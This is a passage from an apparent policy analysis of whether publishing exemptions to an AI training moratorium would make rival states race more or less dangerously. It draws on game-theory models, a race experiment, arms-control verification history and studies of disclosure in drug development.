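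The range depends heavily on the numbers. If the hazard rate falls to 0.6 and the discount rate rises to 0.3, with α and β unchanged, the same formulas give a range of 57% to 70%. At 60% trust, joint stopping would fail once the average lag fell below about 2.9, and stopping first would be worthwhile only below about 1.05. These numbers also meet a condition that Fudenberg and Koh state but their own example doesn't meet, that r should exceed α − β, although the formulas don't appear to need it. So faster news could also do harm between rivals who trust each other moderately, if the danger is less extreme and they care less about the distant future.

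### Adjustable speeds and hidden models

A state can leave a moratorium, so a model in which stopping is permanent describes one poorly. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), each firm can choose any speed between zero and one and change it at any time. The model also includes a safety threshold, the level of capability that safety research and institutions can currently handle. The threshold rises at a fixed speed g, which is slower than a firm's top speed. Disaster is possible only while the more advanced firm is above the threshold, and the danger tends to grow as that firm gets further above it. A firm that pauses above the threshold remains dangerous until the threshold catches up.

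Racing means always going at full speed. Under the pacing strategy, a firm that is behind races to catch up, while the leader may slow down or wait for it. When the firms are level and on the threshold, they both move at speed g. Which of these can be an equilibrium depends on the danger of racing, which Fudenberg and Koh summarise in one number, the effective hazard:

- **Below (1 − g)(α − β), only racing is an equilibrium.** Racing adds more to both firms' profits than the danger takes away, so neither wants to pace forever.
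- **Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both are equilibria.** Both firms would do better if they paced together, but a firm that slows down alone gives up its own growth while its rival's progress still hurts it.
- **Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and constant racing is not.** Even a firm facing a rival that always races gains by slowing down for a while.

For example, if g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case with an effective hazard of 0.9, in which one firm starts slightly ahead. If its rival is going to race regardless, the leader's payoff is 0.3396 if it slows down until the rival catches up and 0.3448 if it races at once. It therefore races, though it would pace if its rival did too. Pacing becomes more attractive when safety research is faster, the danger is greater or the firms are more patient.

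Companies have models that they have not yet released, so their rivals learn of new capabilities late. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a rival sees a new capability only when the company deploys it, after a fixed lag L. Two firms can both hold to a slower speed, g, on the understanding that any departure will start a race. But a firm that secretly speeds up from g to full speed, which is 1, builds a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival notices. The rival can then race as well, but it never closes the gap. A longer lag gives a cheating firm a larger lead, which makes cheating more tempting.

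The maximum lag at which pacing can hold depends on the danger. Pacing fails at any lag in the lowest region and can hold at any lag in the highest. In between, if the hazard rate always stays below the upper cutoff, pacing can hold only if L is below a critical value. With r = 3, the other numbers as above and a hazard rate that is constant above the threshold, their formula gives a critical lag of 0.09 for a hazard rate of 0.6, 0.27 for 0.75 and 0.61 for 0.9. Firms that face only moderate danger therefore need much faster news than firms that face severe danger. Joint racing also remains possible at every lag, so transparency can make pacing possible without guaranteeing it.

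Shorter lags never hurt pacing in this model, unlike in *Racing to Ruin*. One reason is that each firm knows the other is rational. Another is that a firm that catches its rival cheating can start racing again, whereas in *Racing to Ruin* a firm that has stopped can do nothing to a rival that keeps racing. A moratorium is closer to this model in that respect, but governments also distrust each other, and neither paper combines distrust with the ability to restart. Fudenberg and Koh note that reversible stopping would undermine the argument for a ceiling. The threat of resuming could make both firms stop much earlier, or keep them racing beyond the ceiling.

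### A warning that has to come sooner each year

The lag a moratorium can tolerate may also shrink over time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that pause while watching for secret advances, with the weaker one six months behind. In its example, a country's payoff is 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it advances secretly and isn't caught in time, and 1.0 if the other side catches it in time and restarts the race. A 32% chance of being caught in time is enough to make cheating no better than complying.

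Cheating becomes harder to detect in time as the pause goes on. Gan assumes that computing power keeps doubling every six months during the pause, even though neither country is using it to build stronger models. At the start, the weaker country would need 12 months of secret work to catch up. A year into the pause it would need 8.6 months, and after two years only 5.7. A system that takes ten months to detect cheating would therefore be fast enough at the start but too slow a year later.

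Quicker detection costs more, and its cost eventually exceeds what either country gains from the pause. With Gan's numbers, this happens after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to 31.8 months, and doubling it rules the agreement out from the start. Gan does not offer these figures as forecasts and says that some of the values behind them were chosen without evidence. The finding that the cost eventually exceeds the gain is more robust, provided that the stock of chips keeps growing during the pause and that neither cheaper monitoring nor larger gains from cooperation make up for that growth. A moratorium that also limited chip production would delay that point.

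### What carries over to a register

In the model in *Racing to Ruin*, the only news is that a rival has stopped. State B learns nearly the opposite from Developer X's entry in the published exemptions, which shows that State A is lawfully continuing. State B can infer restraint only from the absence of other entries, which is as ambiguous as hearing nothing is in the model. Publishing exemptions therefore does not, by itself, spread news of a stop faster.

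The entry could also change how much State B trusts State A. A government that permits a very large run might be cautious and stop on 29 May, or it might always find a reason to continue. In Fudenberg and Koh's worked example with an average lag of 1, two rational firms can stop together if each thinks there is a 13% chance that the other is rational, but at 8% they always race. So a small loss of trust could matter more than a large gain in speed, although neither paper models how an exemption would affect trust.

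Rivals could learn of restraint from a register if it also recorded when training runs ended or exemptions were given up. State A might report that Developer X had finished its run or given up an exemption unused, and inspectors might confirm this within days. The drawback from *Racing to Ruin* could then arise, because State B would have more reason to keep its own cluster running if it expected quick confirmation that Developer X had finished. The end of a run is also much weaker evidence of restraint than a permanent stop, since State A could grant another exemption later.

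A register would be more useful in the setting of *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, where the news concerns capabilities that a company has not yet deployed. If Developer X planned to release its model in September, an entry on 1 March would give State B six months' extra notice. But the lag is harmful because it hides departures from the agreed pace, and a covert run would not be on the register. Fudenberg and Koh instead suggest placing evaluators from an outside organisation such as METR inside the companies to track internal progress. Evaluators could spot undeclared work, though only at the companies that admit them.

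Both papers also assume that the news is true and eventually arrives. Gan assumes that every finding of a secret advance is correct. Real monitors would start with incomplete information. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify international AI agreements, the research group Epoch AI used public sources to locate facilities housing 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch looked only for large and visible sites, so a government with spies and inspectors should do better. Still, Developer X's 130,000 chips would be less than 1% of the world's total. If State B might never hear about a covert run, the average lag is a poor measure of the risk it faces.

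*Racing to Ruin* also assumes that the danger ends when development stops. But someone could steal or misuse the model from an exempted run years later. Fudenberg and Koh briefly consider a version in which the danger persists, and it reverses one of their results. In that version, a firm has more reason to stop when the next step would add a lot of danger relative to the existing danger. Suppose the discount rate is 0.05 and each further step adds 0.05 to the hazard rate. If the existing hazard rate is 0.1, the firm stops once its profit growth falls to 33%. If the existing rate is 0.3, it continues until growth falls to 14%, because it has less of a future left to protect. Rivals who already feel in danger from each other's models may therefore be harder to stop, however quickly they learn of each other's restraint.

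Both papers model two players who earn the same profits from the same technology. Fudenberg and Koh extend the ceiling to more than two firms when news is instant, but they don't extend their results on slow news or distrust. Real rivals differ in chips, talent and what they stand to lose. A single exemption widens these differences because Developer X can train for 90 days while its competitors have to wait.

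## What happens when rivals learn who is ahead

State B may care more about how far ahead State A is than about whether State A has stopped, and an exemption is some evidence of that lead. To get permission for a run of 5×10²⁶ operations, Developer X presumably had to show officials that it had the chips, staff and methods to carry it out, which few developers could do. By 29 May it will also have a model larger than its competitors may legally train. State B could easily read the list of exemptions as a ranking of developers with Developer X at the top.

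### Why the list is a poor league table

The strongest developer may not have applied. It might have finished a better model before the moratorium began, be improving its training methods with runs below the limit, or not want inspectors on its premises. Developer X may also be capable of much more than its run shows, because the safety question concerns an older training method or because officials approved only half the computation it requested. And the list ranks developers, while State B mostly worries about states. State A's best work might be in a military laboratory that never appears on the list.

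Research on commercial secrecy gives another reason not to draw conclusions from a developer's absence from the exemption list. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (Song and Zhao, 2018) models two firms working on a two-stage project whose first stage may be impossible. A firm that solves the first stage can either announce the solution and take the credit, which lets its rival use it too, or keep quiet and work on the second stage alone. In equilibrium, firms announce early successes, hide later ones in the hope that the rival is about to give up, and quit if success takes too long. A silent firm may therefore be ahead or may have quit, and it is just as hard to tell where a developer with no exemption stands.

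Even if State B reads the entry correctly and learns the true gap between the two sides, that knowledge could make the race either safer or more dangerous.

### A race in which safety costs speed

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states racing to build a powerful and dangerous technology. Each state has a capability x, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum μ. It then chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety work slows a state down, so its performance in the race is k = x − s.

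The winner uses the technology. With probability s this goes well, and otherwise there is a disaster that hurts both states equally. A state gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − η if its rival wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. Here η measures enmity. At η = 1, a state considers its rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Better performance raises a state's chance of winning but does not guarantee it. State B wins with probability

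1 / (1 + e^(−m(k_B − k_A)))

where m is the decisiveness of the race, meaning how strongly a small lead raises the chance of victory. With a performance lead of 0.1, State B wins 52.5% of the time if m = 1 and 88% of the time if m = 20.

This difference determines whether a state gains by cutting corners. If two equally capable states both choose full safety and η = 0.9, each wins half the time and has an expected payoff of 0.55, with 0.5 from its own victories and 0.05 from its rival's. If State B cuts its safety to 0.9, it gets a lead of 0.1. At m = 1 its expected payoff falls to 0.52, because a slightly better chance of winning doesn't make up for a 10% risk of disaster when it wins. At m = 20 its expected payoff rises to 0.80. State A has the same incentive, so the two keep undercutting each other until both have safety of 2/(mη), which is 0.11 at m = 20.

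The table shows the risk of disaster when both states know the gap in capability between them. The figures come from solving the model's equations with η = 0.9.

| Decisiveness m | Chance of winning with a performance lead of 0.1 | Disaster risk, equal capability | Disaster risk, gap of 0.5 | Disaster risk, gap of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 60% | 44% | 32% | 10% |
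| 6 | 65% | 63% | 46% | 10% |
| 20 | 88% | 89% | 54% | 4% |

Evenly matched states take the greatest risks because a small cut in safety can decide who wins. A state with a large lead will probably win even if it is careful. In these calculations, it is mainly the leader that becomes more careful as the gap grows, whereas Emery-Xu and colleagues describe both rivals as competing less when they are far apart. At m = 6 and a gap of 1, the laggard still chooses safety of only about 0.3, but the overall risk is low because the laggard wins only 15% of the time.

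### Secrecy against openness

Emery-Xu and colleagues compare three situations. With no information, neither state knows even its own capability, so both choose the same level of safety. With private information, each state knows only its own capability. A strong state expects to win and chooses a higher level of safety, while a weak one chooses a lower level in the hope of catching up. With public information, each state knows both capabilities.

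In the model, a race in which no team knows any team's capability, even its own, is always at least as safe as one in which each team knows only its own. Whether making capabilities public is safer than keeping them private depends on the race's decisiveness, m, which is how much a small lead raises the chance of winning. In the main example, with μ = 1.44 and η = 0.9, public information is safer when m is below 6 and more dangerous when m is above 6. Openness lets a leader see that its rival is far behind, so it can stop cutting corners, but it also shows close rivals that they are close, which gives them a reason to cut more. The second effect outweighs the first when the race is decisive.

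The paper illustrates this with historical cases. The Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik in October 1957, and the United States, which had given its own satellite programme low priority, launched a satellite within four months. South Africa had secretly built six nuclear weapons by 1990 without setting off a race. These cases fit the model, but they were chosen to illustrate it and do not test it. South Africa's neighbours had no nuclear programmes to speed up, so it is hard to credit secrecy with preventing a race.

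The model also omits most of the ways State B could respond to a register. A state in the model can decide how carefully to race, but it can't decline to race, buy more chips or leave a moratorium. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that information could play a different role where agreements are possible, because each side could make its own restraint depend on the other's. A register would also let State B learn something about State A's capability, while State A would learn nothing about State B's unless State B published a list too.

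### When the better performer always wins

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) reach a harsher conclusion about openness in *Racing to the Precipice*, using an earlier and better-known model. They conclude that the danger grows as AI teams learn more about each other's capabilities and their own. Their model has the same variables as the Emery-Xu model (capabilities, safety levels and enmity), but it allows any number of teams, and the team with the best performance always wins. For two teams, it is the Emery-Xu model with m raised to infinity.

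When luck plays no part, openness can either lower or raise the risk of disaster. Suppose enmity is 0.9 and State A's capability is 1.4. If State A knows only its own capability, it chooses safety of 1.4/1.9, or 0.74, and the risk of disaster if it wins is 26%. If it learns that State B's capability is 0.4, its lead of 1 is large enough for it to choose full safety, and the risk falls to zero. If it learns that State B's capability is 1.3, it must match an opponent that will give up nearly all safety to win, so its own safety drops to 0.11 and the risk rises to 89%.

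Whether openness is worse on average depends on how often rivals turn out to be close. Armstrong and colleagues are less categorical about this in the body of their report than in the abstract. When enmity is low and capability counts for little compared with corner-cutting (a low μ), openness can be safer even though the better performer always wins. At enmity of 0.5 and μ = 0.5, their formulas for two teams give a disaster risk of 67% with public information and 78% with private. If μ rises to 2, public information becomes the riskier condition, at 23% compared with 19%. With private information, a reckless winner emerges only if both teams are weak, whereas with public information the teams only need to be close. As the range of capabilities widens, it becomes rare for both teams to be weak faster than it becomes rare for them to be close.

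Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute their milder verdict to the role of luck in the race. When a small lead no longer guarantees victory, close rivals gain less from cutting safety, so learning that they are close does less harm. This reasoning is sound, but they may overestimate how much luck helps. In the private case, their formula makes the chance of winning depend on capability, whereas their model defines it by performance. Strong states choose more safety, which narrows the differences in performance and makes luck matter more than the formula allows.

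At m = 4, the published formula gives a risk of about 36% with private information, compared with 31% with public information. A rough numerical solution from the stated payoffs puts the private risk at about 23%, which would make secrecy safer at m = 4 as well. The switch at m = 6 would then result only from the approximation. The case for openness at low decisiveness is therefore weaker than the paper's abstract suggests, at least between states with strong enmity. The danger of openness between close rivals in a decisive race doesn't depend on this formula.

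### Laggards who gamble and laggards who give up

In both models, rivals are more dangerous when they are close. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find an exception in *Safety Not Guaranteed*. They model two states that can each wait until they understand a technology well enough to use it safely, or use it early and accept the risk. If the two are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard does not use the risky technology unless it catches up. If they are highly hostile and the laggard is fairly close, it cuts corners to gamble for an advantage. In that case, the shared risk falls if the laggard draws level, because it can then compete without gambling.

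The worst news for State B may be that it is behind but still has a chance. If a register showed State A far ahead, State B might give up on the race, but a modest lead in a period of intense hostility might push it into a covert training run with little attention to safety.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that when states are holding back from the riskiest technologies, making those technologies safer may encourage states to use them, which can cancel or even reverse the benefit. A safety exemption could have this effect too if State A published the findings of a successful safety-research run by Developer X and State B decided that a large model was now safe enough to train.

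Economists have also studied whether news of a lead discourages the follower in ordinary contests, where competitors work to win a prize and nobody risks a disaster. *Chasing Contests* (Chen and Liu, 2024) examines a contest in which the leader has already made one of two necessary breakthroughs and the chaser has made neither. The organiser can announce the chaser's first breakthrough at once or reveal only the final result. Hiding the chaser's progress never makes it give up earlier and, if anything, tends to keep it trying for longer.

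A race can intensify even when the follower is discouraged. In *Contest Architecture with Public Disclosures* (2019), some competitors move before others, and the organiser decides how often to reveal what they have done. More disclosure raises total effort. Later movers work less, but earlier movers work more because they can deter the others by visibly working hard. *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018) finds that the effect can be large enough for five players who move one after another, each seeing the earlier moves, to put in more total effort than 24 players who move at the same time.

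If Developer X expected a public entry to discourage its competitors, it would have a reason to ask for the largest run possible, and State A might have a similar reason to grant it. The register would then encourage larger exemptions even if it discouraged every rival who read it. The analogy is loose, since an official has to approve the run and competitors in these models cannot cheat, but it points to a drawback that would not show up in State B's behaviour.

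Older work on research races agrees more closely with Emery-Xu and colleagues. Song and Zhao summarise two classic models in which firms are most willing to increase their research effort when the race is close. Across the contest literature as a whole, news of a lead can therefore either spur or discourage the follower, depending on the size of the lead and whether the leader can put on a show of strength.

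### An experiment with a visible race

People do not always behave as these models predict. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited participants online, paired them and asked each to run a company in a technology race. They analysed the choices of 338 people.

In each round, both players chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe also paid more per round. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units of experimental money, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, to a maximum of 10%,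 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

The data supported none of the main hypotheses the researchers had registered in advance. They expected players to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but both groups chose Unsafe about 56% of the time. Players' willingness to take risks, measured in a separate set of gambles, did not predict how they raced. A group with a maximum risk of 10%, added later, chose Unsafe 64% of the time, significantly more than the other two.

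The clearest of the other patterns was an apparent response to the opponent. In the main analyses, the odds of choosing Unsafe roughly doubled after the opponent had done so in the previous round. But in the preregistered type of analysis, which allows each pair to have its own general level of risk-taking, the odds rose by only about a third, and the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Some of the apparent response may therefore reflect pairs in which both players were bolder than average.

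The effect of falling behind was less certain. When both players had just chosen Safe, each extra step a player was ahead reduced their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter in one of the two fullest analyses. In the other, the effect was smaller and not statistically significant. Players who had just chosen Unsafe against a safe opponent took, if anything, slightly more risks when ahead.

All of these patterns come from exploratory analysis, and Fernández Domingos and Han warn that they do not establish cause and effect. The larger problem for the dispute over registers is that every player saw the opponent's choices, accumulated risk and progress, so the experiment can't show whether disclosure made players more or less reckless. A direct test would show progress to half of the pairs and hide it from the rest.

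In the experiment, a lead of just half a step also won the whole prize. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, against an opponent who always chooses Safe, a player who also stays Safe shares the prize and gets 59 units. A player who chooses Unsafe just once wins outright and can expect about 99, even allowing for a 10% chance of a setback. Many players may have worked this out, which would help to explain why raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% changed so little. The setback also hurt only the winner, whereas two governments facing a shared disaster would have more reason to hold back and would also have to fear each other's carelessness.

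### How decisive is a race to build AI?

Nobody has measured m for AI, and Emery-Xu and colleagues concede that it is difficult to quantify. They expect it to be low in the early stages of research, when luck and unforeseen ideas matter a lot, and high once developers know what they are building and how to build it. Roussel and colleagues' model of a superintelligence race represents the same idea as technological uncertainty. As that uncertainty approaches zero in the model, the smallest advantage in capability guarantees victory.

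Frontier training may already be quite decisive, since developers have trained many generations of similar models and can often predict that a larger run will produce a better one. But nobody knows which method will lead to superintelligence, or whether any current one will. The race may also have no finishing line, in which case a developer that is ahead in June could be behind by December. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum noted that a lead could also widen if AI speeds up AI research, or vanish if a rival steals the model.

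In the Emery-Xu model, enmity (η) matters as much as decisiveness (m) when two states are equal and know it. Safety then depends only on the product of m and η, and both states choose full safety if the product is 2 or less. At m = 4 and η = 0.9, the risk of disaster is 44%, but halving the enmity reduces it to zero. But Rendall and colleagues suggest that officials in an AI race could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if lagging behind a rival seemed unacceptable. Such officials would have a high η, and even a moderately decisive race between them would be dangerous.

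State B's response also depends on whether it thinks the race is decisive and whether it thinks State A does. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that a state might cut corners because it thinks its rival sees the race as decisive, even if it doesn't see the race that way itself. The exemption could create that impression. If State A permits a run so far above the limit, State B may suspect that State A expects something important from it, whatever purpose the entry gives.

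These beliefs can change quickly. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing important results on nuclear fission. By 1942 the United States could forecast fairly accurately how long a bomb would take and had begun to hide its results. By 1944 the cost of the Manhattan Project had reached 0.4% of American GDP. If AI follows the same path, a register that does little harm early in a moratorium could become dangerous as researchers get closer to superintelligence. Closing the register at that point would not fully solve the problem, because State B would probably guess why.

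## What a register could reveal about plans and methods

State B might hope to learn from the register how State A trains its models, as well as who is ahead. Learning that State A has a large cluster of chips would tell State B something about its own position in the race. Learning State A's training methods would be more useful, because State B could use them to improve that position. Developer X's entry reveals a fair amount about who is ahead but almost nothing about training methods.

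### From operations to chips

State B can estimate how many chips Developer X needs by doing two divisions with the figures in the entry. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so performing 5×10²⁶ operations in that time requires about 6.4×10¹⁹ a second. If each chip performs 4×10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of an H100's theoretical peak, Developer X needs about 160,000 chips. At 50% of peak, it needs about 130,000. If its chips are twice as fast as H100s, it needs half as many.

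Even if the figure for speed is right, 160,000 chips is closer to a minimum than to an estimate. Developer X doesn't have to take the full 90 days, and with 240,000 chips it could finish in 60 and leave a month for breakdowns. But it might have asked for more operations than it expects to use, as a sensible applicant would, and then it could need fewer chips.

The number of operations doesn't reveal the model's design either. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each fragment of training text. The permitted run could produce a model with one trillion parameters trained on 83 trillion fragments, or one with two trillion parameters trained on 42 trillion. To copy the model, State B would need either the training data and algorithms or the weights, which are the finished model's parameters. The entry contains none of these, but it could still help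 a thief by showing which company to target and that it should have something worth stealing by the end of May.

A second entry could reveal more than the first. Suppose State A also permits Developer Y to run 3×10²⁶ operations over 60 days, starting on 1 April. At the same speed per chip, that run needs about 145,000 chips while Developer X's run is still under way, so State A must have at least 305,000 chips available for training. If Developer Y started on 1 June instead, the two developers could use the same chips, and State B would learn nothing new about State A's total.

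State B could use several years of entries to estimate how often State A's developers start a large run and when to expect the next. The stated purposes might show a shift in research, say from language to biology. A request to repeat a run might mean that the first attempt had failed. If no entry ever listed more than 160,000 chips, State B might suspect that State A had no more to spare.

### Enough to prove compliance, too little to exploit

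States sometimes refuse monitoring because of what else it would expose. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) builds a theory on this, starting from the premise that arms races are expensive and both sides would be better off agreeing to the likely result without paying for the weapons. Coe and Vaynman think the usual explanation for why states don't do so, fear of secret cheating, is incomplete, because a state that wanted to prove its honesty could let the other side look wherever it liked.

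In their model, one state may secretly arm while another watches it. The watching state can reward the other for complying, and withdraws the reward if it discovers cheating. A deal without inspectors can hold if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

where

- τ is the chance that the watching state detects a secret weapons effort in a given period;
- λ is the chance that the effort succeeds in that period;
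- S is what the two states together save by having a deal;
- G is what the cheating state gains from having the weapon, compared with being caught and punished;
- k is the cost of the effort;
- δ is the value today of a payoff of 1 in the next period.

The left side is the reward a cheating state can expect to lose, either because the other state detects the effort or because the finished weapon reveals it. The right side is what the cheating state can expect to gain.

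Suppose, using invented numbers, that peace is worth 100 to the two states together, while a conflict would leave the watching state with 60 and the other with 35, so a deal saves 5. Having the weapon would raise the other state's payoff from 35 to 60, a gain of 25. If k = 0.1, λ = 5% and δ = 0.99, the watching state needs at least a 19% chance of detecting the effort in each period. If the weapon is twice as likely to succeed in each period, the watching state needs at least a 42% chance.

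Satellites and spies may meet this requirement. If they don't, the monitored state has to let inspectors in, and the inspectors may learn things that would help their own side in a conflict. In the example with λ = 5%, the deal fails once that knowledge raises the watching state's 60 to more than about 64, because no division of the 100 would then give both states as much as they could get by breaking the agreement.

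Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off. They find that if inspections gave the watching state no advantage, a deal would always be possible, because more inspection could make up for any temptation to cheat. When the trade-off is severe, any inspection thorough enough to reassure one side is too dangerous for the other to accept.

A published list carries much less risk than an inspector. But Coe and Vaynman count voluntary reports as a form of openness and warn that readers may infer things the state didn't mean to disclose. They also assume that a state will already have revealed anything that strengthens its position. If so, any military information that a compulsory register adds will be something State A didn't want to publish.

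### Palaces, stockpiles and missile factories

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three sets of cases, beginning with Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had suspended its work on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons by 1996, though it planned to resume once sanctions ended. It still kept obstructing inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the security office that had hidden the weapons programmes and also guarded Saddam. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used visits to coordinate with coup plotters. In captured recordings, Saddam and senior officials discuss whether agreeing to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

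This case supports the theory well but is a poor guide to a register, because the danger to Saddam came from people walking through the buildings where he lived, and reading a register doesn't give anyone that access.

Britain's fears between the world wars are a closer parallel. The great powers agreed to limit large warships, which took years to build in shipyards that spies could watch. Limits on armies and air forces would have needed inspectors, because a country could quickly call up conscripts or turn civilian aircraft factories to military use. Britain refused to accept inspectors. In 1932 the Admiralty wrote that some stocks of war material had become dangerously low, which was acceptable only as long as other countries didn't know. British leaders also worried that France would lose faith in Britain's promise to defend it against Germany once it saw what the First Lord of the Admiralty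 called the "bareness of the cupboard".

A register publishes quantities, which are largely what Britain wanted to hide. If State B had assumed that State A had 500,000 chips for training, a long series of entries that never listed more than 160,000 might make State B bolder. A single entry wouldn't have this effect, because it shows only the minimum number of chips State A has. State A's allies would also be reading the entries.

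During the Cold War, medium-range missiles were harder to limit than long-range missiles in silos because they travelled on launchers that satellites could miss. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections anywhere and at any time, but then concluded that it couldn't accept its own proposal because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology and radar. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 avoided this problem with narrower inspections. For one missile factory, the United States proposed a sensor that would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of the others. The Soviet leadership had meanwhile decided that inspections were more likely to embarrass its military than to weaken it.

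The documents show that officials in all three settings worried about the trade-off. It is harder to say how often the trade-off prevents an agreement. Coe and Vaynman point out that these arms races account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, but that figure measures the size of the races, not how many deals the trade-off blocked. Nearly all of the evidence also concerns inspectors. The factory sensor is probably the most useful example for a register, because it shows that two hostile states can sometimes choose what to reveal carefully enough to satisfy both.

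### Better instruments and worse suspicions

New technology doesn't necessarily ease the trade-off. Vaynman (2021), in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, expects small satellites to help, because they watch from outside a country's borders and would be there with or without an agreement. Equipment that needs the host's consent is more of a problem, because the host will want to limit what it collects and confirm afterwards that it collected nothing else. Vaynman calls the ability to do both demonstrable control. A fixed camera with an agreed resolution offers more of it than a human inspector, who offers little because the host can't control where she looks or check what she remembers.

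Vaynman considers it particularly hard for a state to tell what the other side's AI might extract from monitoring data, because the other side will want to keep the system's workings secret. She concludes that AI monitoring will make agreements less likely, even though it would speed up the analysis.

State A decides what to print in a register, but it can't control what other information State B combines with the entries. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) discusses this problem for an agreement under which the United States and China would declare every training run above a limit in advance. He warns that even summary reports could reveal the rhythm of a laboratory's experiments, and that a rival could compare the reports with satellite images, power consumption, hiring, publications and supplies of parts. The rival could also store the reports and analyse them again years later with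 better AI. To judge whether an entry is harmless, State A therefore has to guess what State B's future systems will be able to infer from it.

Daley's larger worry is that these problems make each other worse. A state that fears spying hands over less information, so its rival is less sure that it is complying. Opponents of the agreement then use that uncertainty to demand stricter checks, which make the first state more afraid of spying.

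Daley's example is the 1963 attempt to ban all nuclear tests. Instruments couldn't always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so a complete ban needed some inspections on the ground. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev proposed three a year and the United States asked for seven. Both figures were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, not findings from seismology. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty, and the treaty they signed later that year didn't ban underground tests.

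A register could start a similar argument. State B might ask how it can know that Developer X's run will stop at 5×10²⁶ operations, and request the computer logs. State A might refuse because the logs would show how Developer X organises its training. State B's hardliners could then cite the refusal, which they couldn't have done if State A had published nothing. Daley supports the idea of this cycle with history and reasoning but doesn't measure how fast it would develop, and the superpowers did later agree on missile inspections. The cycle seems likely to be worst where a government already has powerful opponents of the moratorium.

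His remedy is to design monitoring that separates proof of compliance from everything else, and to let the monitored side check what the other side has collected. He says it is still conjectural whether this would work against a hostile state. A register could more simply publish ranges. An entry for "between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ operations" over 90 days could correspond to anywhere from about 32,000 to 320,000 chips. That would hide the size of State A's cluster quite well, but the claim would be too vague for State B to compare with a data centre it can see in satellite images.

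### What drug companies did with news of their rivals

Drug companies have long had to disclose their research to competitors, and economists have measured how the competitors responded. In *Information Disclosure and Peer Innovation*, Hsu, Lee and colleagues (2024) studied a 2007 American law that made companies publish the designs and results of their clinical trials, whether or not the drug worked. Companies could already find out that a rival's trial had begun or ended, but the law let them see how the trial was run and what it found.

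The data cover 24,608 yearly observations of company drug projects from 2002 to 2012. Since 2004, medical journals had pushed university researchers to register their trials, so the law should have made the most difference for diseases studied mainly by companies. For those diseases, companies suspended more projects after 2007 and started fewer new ones. Across all projects, the likelihood of suspension rose by about 5%. Hsu and colleagues attribute this mostly to companies learning from the details of other companies' failures.

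Before the law, companies reacted in the opposite way. When rivals suspended projects, a company became less likely to suspend its own, presumably because it had a better chance of winning the market. Companies then had about as little information about those suspensions as a register entry would provide. If State A announced only that Developer X had abandoned its run, competitors might see a chance to get ahead. They would be more likely to stop if they also learned that the method didn't work.

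A bare announcement can be enough to change a company's plans if the rival's project is very similar to its own. Krieger (2021), in *Trials and Terminations*, followed 10,639 drug projects between 1997 and 2014, all in phase II trials, usually the first major test of whether a drug works. He compared projects whose companies had recently heard of a rival's failure with projects of the same age, for the same disease, whose companies had not. On average, companies dropped 1.2% of projects each quarter. That rate more than doubled in the six months after the failure of a rival drug that acted on the same biological target and treated the same disease. It rose by about 18% if the failed drug acted on the same target but treated a different disease. It did not clearly change if the failed drug treated the same disease but worked in a different way.

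Most of this news reached competitors through press releases, company documents and financial filings, often with little detail. Krieger's results conflict less than they seem to with those of Hsu and colleagues, because Hsu and colleagues grouped together all the projects for a disease, including drugs that worked in different ways. For an AI developer, the equivalent of a shared biological target would be a shared training method. The entry for Developer X doesn't name one, so a competitor would struggle to tell whether a failure was a warning or an opportunity.

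Disclosure can also make companies wait. In 2017, American regulators tightened the reporting rules for clinical trials. *Disclosure and the Pace of Drug Development*, by Cunningham, Ederer and colleagues, found that companies then reported 78% of completed phase II trials within two years, up from 68%. The companies' research also slowed. The median phase II trial lengthened from about 700 days to about 900, and the share of phase I trials followed by another trial within a year fell from nearly 70% to below 50%.

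Cunningham and colleagues call these before-and-after comparisons suggestive, since trials might have slowed for other reasons. They have better evidence that companies were waiting for each other. Only from 2017 onwards were companies less likely to start a trial when many related trials had finished but not yet reported results. In their model, a company would rather let a competitor pay for an experiment and then read the result, if that result is likely to be reported and to be relevant to its own project.

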